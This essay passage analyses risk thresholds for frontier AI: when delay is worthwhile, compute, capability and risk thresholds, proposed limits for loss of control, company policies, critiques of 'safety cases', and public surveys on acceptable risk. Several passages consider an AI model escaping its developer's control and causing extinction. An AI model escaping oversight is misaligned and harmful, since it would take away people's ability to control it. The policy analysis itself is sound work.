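*The A.I. Dilemma* compares using AI with never using it. A government could also wait until researchers have made AI safer, and Jones accepts that this might be the best choice. But if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime, people will die because of the wait, and limits on imposed risk don't count those deaths.

Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of when delaying AI is worthwhile. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, each year of delay adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk of death, which is 40 million deaths among eight billion people. If only people alive now count, and every death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.4%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about five points.

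This probably overstates the harm of delay. New treatments take years to reach patients, so AI wouldn't halve the death rate at once. Most people who die of disease are old, whereas extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. Counting future generations makes extinction worse still, unless delay harms them too. But delay could achieve nothing if companies spend the time building more powerful systems and learn little about controlling them. The case for waiting depends mainly on how much safer a year of work would make AI, which a limit such as one in a million does not measure.

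### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* how companies and regulators could use limits like HSE's for the most advanced models. They distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It is easy to measure but says little about danger, so it is useful only for picking out models that need a closer look.
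- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards or stop.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

A risk threshold is the most principled of these, because it concerns the harm itself. A company that sets one in advance can't later decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A risk threshold also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas two capability thresholds might permit very different amounts of risk. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can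 do, and governments, which know more about the terrorists who might use them.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most one in 1,000. Analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and that a model with a certain capability would raise each group's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Across all 20 groups, the model would add two in 1,000 to the yearly chance, which is twice the limit. If safeguards stop three-quarters of the groups from getting any help, the added risk falls to 0.5 in 1,000, and the company may release the model with those safeguards.

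The example also shows why they don't want the decision to rest on the number alone. If 50 groups attempt an attack instead of 20, the added risk with safeguards is 0.00125, which is over the limit. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to prefer the figure of 20. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require the company to have separate outside experts estimate each step.

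A threshold also needs a defined scope. American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. Whoever sets an AI limit has to decide whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If each company measures only the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models, it can use their recklessness to excuse its own.

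Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set a limit for each type of risk and that developers prove they are below it. Their examples include one in 1,000 for an economic shock and one in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control that could lead to extinction. They mean these only as illustrations, and their table gives no time period. If the limit for loss of control is yearly and covers the whole industry, it would be ten times stricter than HSE's ceiling for the public. It would still allow up to 80,000 expected deaths a year, since extinction would kill eight billion people. Hubinger's estimate is about 1,000 times higher than this limit.

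If developers bear the burden of proof, a company that can't estimate the risk from its model may not proceed, because it hasn't shown that the risk is below the limit. Regulators treat nuclear plants this way, and it is a sensible rule for a system that could kill everyone. But with a limit as low as one in a million, the rule could amount to a ban, since even a careful safety argument has some chance of being wrong. Supporters of such a limit should say whether they would accept that result.

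### Who sets the number

In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have any clear limit on the probability of harm they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies, but these used capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but did not define them by the likelihood of harm. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or something else. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk but gives no number.

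Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, think this gap has let companies take over a decision that belongs to the public. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that:

1. Engineers can estimate a risk, but only a society can decide how much risk to accept.
2. For nuclear power, elected representatives and regulators made that decision, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.
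3. Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI, so developers set their own, and use a supposed race with China to justify loose ones.
4. Developers have also changed what safety terms mean, which makes their systems look as though they meet the older standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of a changed term is the "safety case". In older industries, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit someone else has set for a particular use. For example, if a dangerous overheating would happen once in ten years without a safety system, and the limit is once in 200,000 years, the safety system may fail no more than once in every 20,000 times it is needed. That requirement falls in the strictest of four standard grades, and engineers can test whether the system meets it. They contrast this with claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe",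 which include no probability or definition of catastrophe.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that such a claim can't be tested against any limit. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, though they want companies to start experimenting with their own. But the history is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Their example of a nuclear threshold is the pair of figures proposed by Starr, an engineer from the industry. Kelly found that officials at several American agencies were using one in a million without knowing where the figure came from. HSE is a better model because it published its reasons and asked for comments.

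A more practical objection is that the old methods assume a known use. A regulator can say what a reactor's cooling system is for, but people use the same AI model to write essays, run software and plan attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety can't be judged in general, so each use needs its own assessment. That works for AI in a weapon or a power station, and their paper is mostly about military systems. It works less well for a model that might escape its developer's control, because the danger would exist before anyone had chosen a use for the model. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such dangers as speculative and think talk of them has helped to weaken standards. But being unable to estimate a danger is also a reason not to assume it is small.

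### What the public would accept

A survey of 933 Australians found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). The university puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, and says experts estimate the risk from AI to be at least 4,000 times higher, or 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. Multiplying the risk per flight by these factors gives about one in 7,500 and one in 1,000.

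These ratios are easy to misread because no unit of AI use corresponds naturally to a flight. A person who flies ten times a year faces a yearly risk of about one in three million, so the respondents seem to want a yearly limit a little stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable level. But we can't tell from their answers how much medical progress or income they would give up for that safety. Michael Noetel, who led the survey, argues in an article for the university (2026) that safeguards would also lead more people to use AI, since nine in ten respondents said they would trust it more with them.

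An American poll seems to show the opposite. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top issues.

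The headline overstates what the poll found. People may leave AI off a list of two issues because they are struggling with rent, or because they doubt that any politician would do much about it. The poll measures how likely people think extinction is and how they rank political issues, not how much risk they would accept. Measuring that would require asking whether they would accept specific risks in return for specific benefits, such as a one in 1,000 chance of extinction for a cure for cancer ten years sooner.
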